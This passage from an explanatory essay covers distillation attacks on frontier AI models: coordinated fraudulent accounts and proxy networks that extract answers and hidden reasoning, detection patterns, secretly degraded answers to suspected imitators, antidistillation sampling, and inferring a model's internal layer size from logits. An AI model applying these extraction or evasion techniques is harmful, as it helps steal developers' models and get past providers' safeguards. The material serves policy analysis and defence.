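Nobody knows G well. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House warned in April that such campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

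The number of answers collected doesn't by itself show how much they improved the student model. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, against 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. But DeepSeek may have collected answers elsewhere or chosen its questions better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the imitator obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

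The available penalties are weak for companies outside the provider's legal reach. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so the developers it accuses there have no legitimate access to lose. The September advisory imposed no sanctions, but the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, proposes them. A Just Security article argues that the government should use its existing legal powers in increasingly severe stages. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. China's threat of countermeasures also makes the US less likely to use sanctions, because retaliation would harm the US.

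Bad publicity doesn't seem to have driven customers away either. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, for the week before the advisory. Chinese models were used more there than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row, months after Anthropic's accusations. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and its most popular model that week came from Tencent, which the agencies didn't accuse.

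A start-up in the provider's own country has more to lose. The provider can sue it there, its customers may worry about buying a disputed product, and investors may ask about the source of its training data. A watermark might deter such a company. But distillation is common among American companies too. Elon Musk testified in a US court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. A provider that demands heavy penalties for distillation might have to pay them itself if it has done the same.

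If the developer never lets outsiders use the student, a is zero and the watermark has no deterrent effect. A company could keep the student for its own programmers, or use it to produce training data for a model it does sell. Account monitoring doesn't depend on a release. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

### Preventing extraction instead

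Monitoring starts with the pattern of queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for personal subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a large business.

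Imitators respond by spreading their queries. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When a provider blocks one route, the software switches to another. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading AI companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse in general, partly because they also want their products to be easy to use.

Recent results look better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data imitators collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate can cover only imitators Anthropic has noticed, so some of the fall could come from imitators learning to avoid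 detection.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. One new defence checks whether the instructions the model sends to other software contain its reasoning. Another discards the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message in the conversation.

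At these rates, an imitator would now need a million attempts to get 2,000 pieces of hidden reasoning, up from about 3,700. A company with thousands of accounts could make that many, but they would be much easier to notice. O'Shei objects that honest customers also lose something, because they pay for the reasoning and use it to catch an automated process that is going wrong.

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the suggested changes, which include shallower reasoning, different but correct solutions, and variations in style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since an imitator who knew could switch to another account. The three immediate actions in the advisory's summary cover these altered answers, monitoring,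 and sharing information between companies, but none mentions watermarks.

Secret changes to a model's answers could harm honest customers, because a business that sends many similar queries can look like an imitator and would then pay full price for worse answers without knowing why. In a June statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that customers would be able to see its interventions against distillation, but not its separate limits on using Claude to develop competing models. Experienced imitators may notice secret changes anyway, since the agencies say that some already run quality checks on the answers to detect such defences.

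Antidistillation sampling alters the choice of each token instead. The provider uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which plausible tokens would do the most harm to a model trained on them, then makes those tokens more likely. This works much like a watermark, but it has to push the answers in a particular direction, which changes the average answer. A watermark can avoid that change by favouring words at random, as Google's tournament does.

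Another defence borrowed from watermarking protects the model's design. If a model calculates its 50,000 or so logits from an internal layer of 4,096 numbers, the sets of logits it produces vary in only 4,096 independent directions. An outsider who can recover complete sets for several thousand queries can therefore work out the size of that layer. Small changes to the logits, like those a green list makes, can hide this pattern, but they don't prevent anyone from training a student on the text of the answers.

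Watermarking can also help a provider check whether its defences against extraction work. A provider that reports a 99% fall in extraction can't count the imitators it has failed to notice. But it can start marking its answers with a new key when it introduces the defences, and later test rival models for both the old and new keys. If recent models carried the new mark as strongly as earlier ones carried the old, the provider would have reason to doubt that its defences were working.
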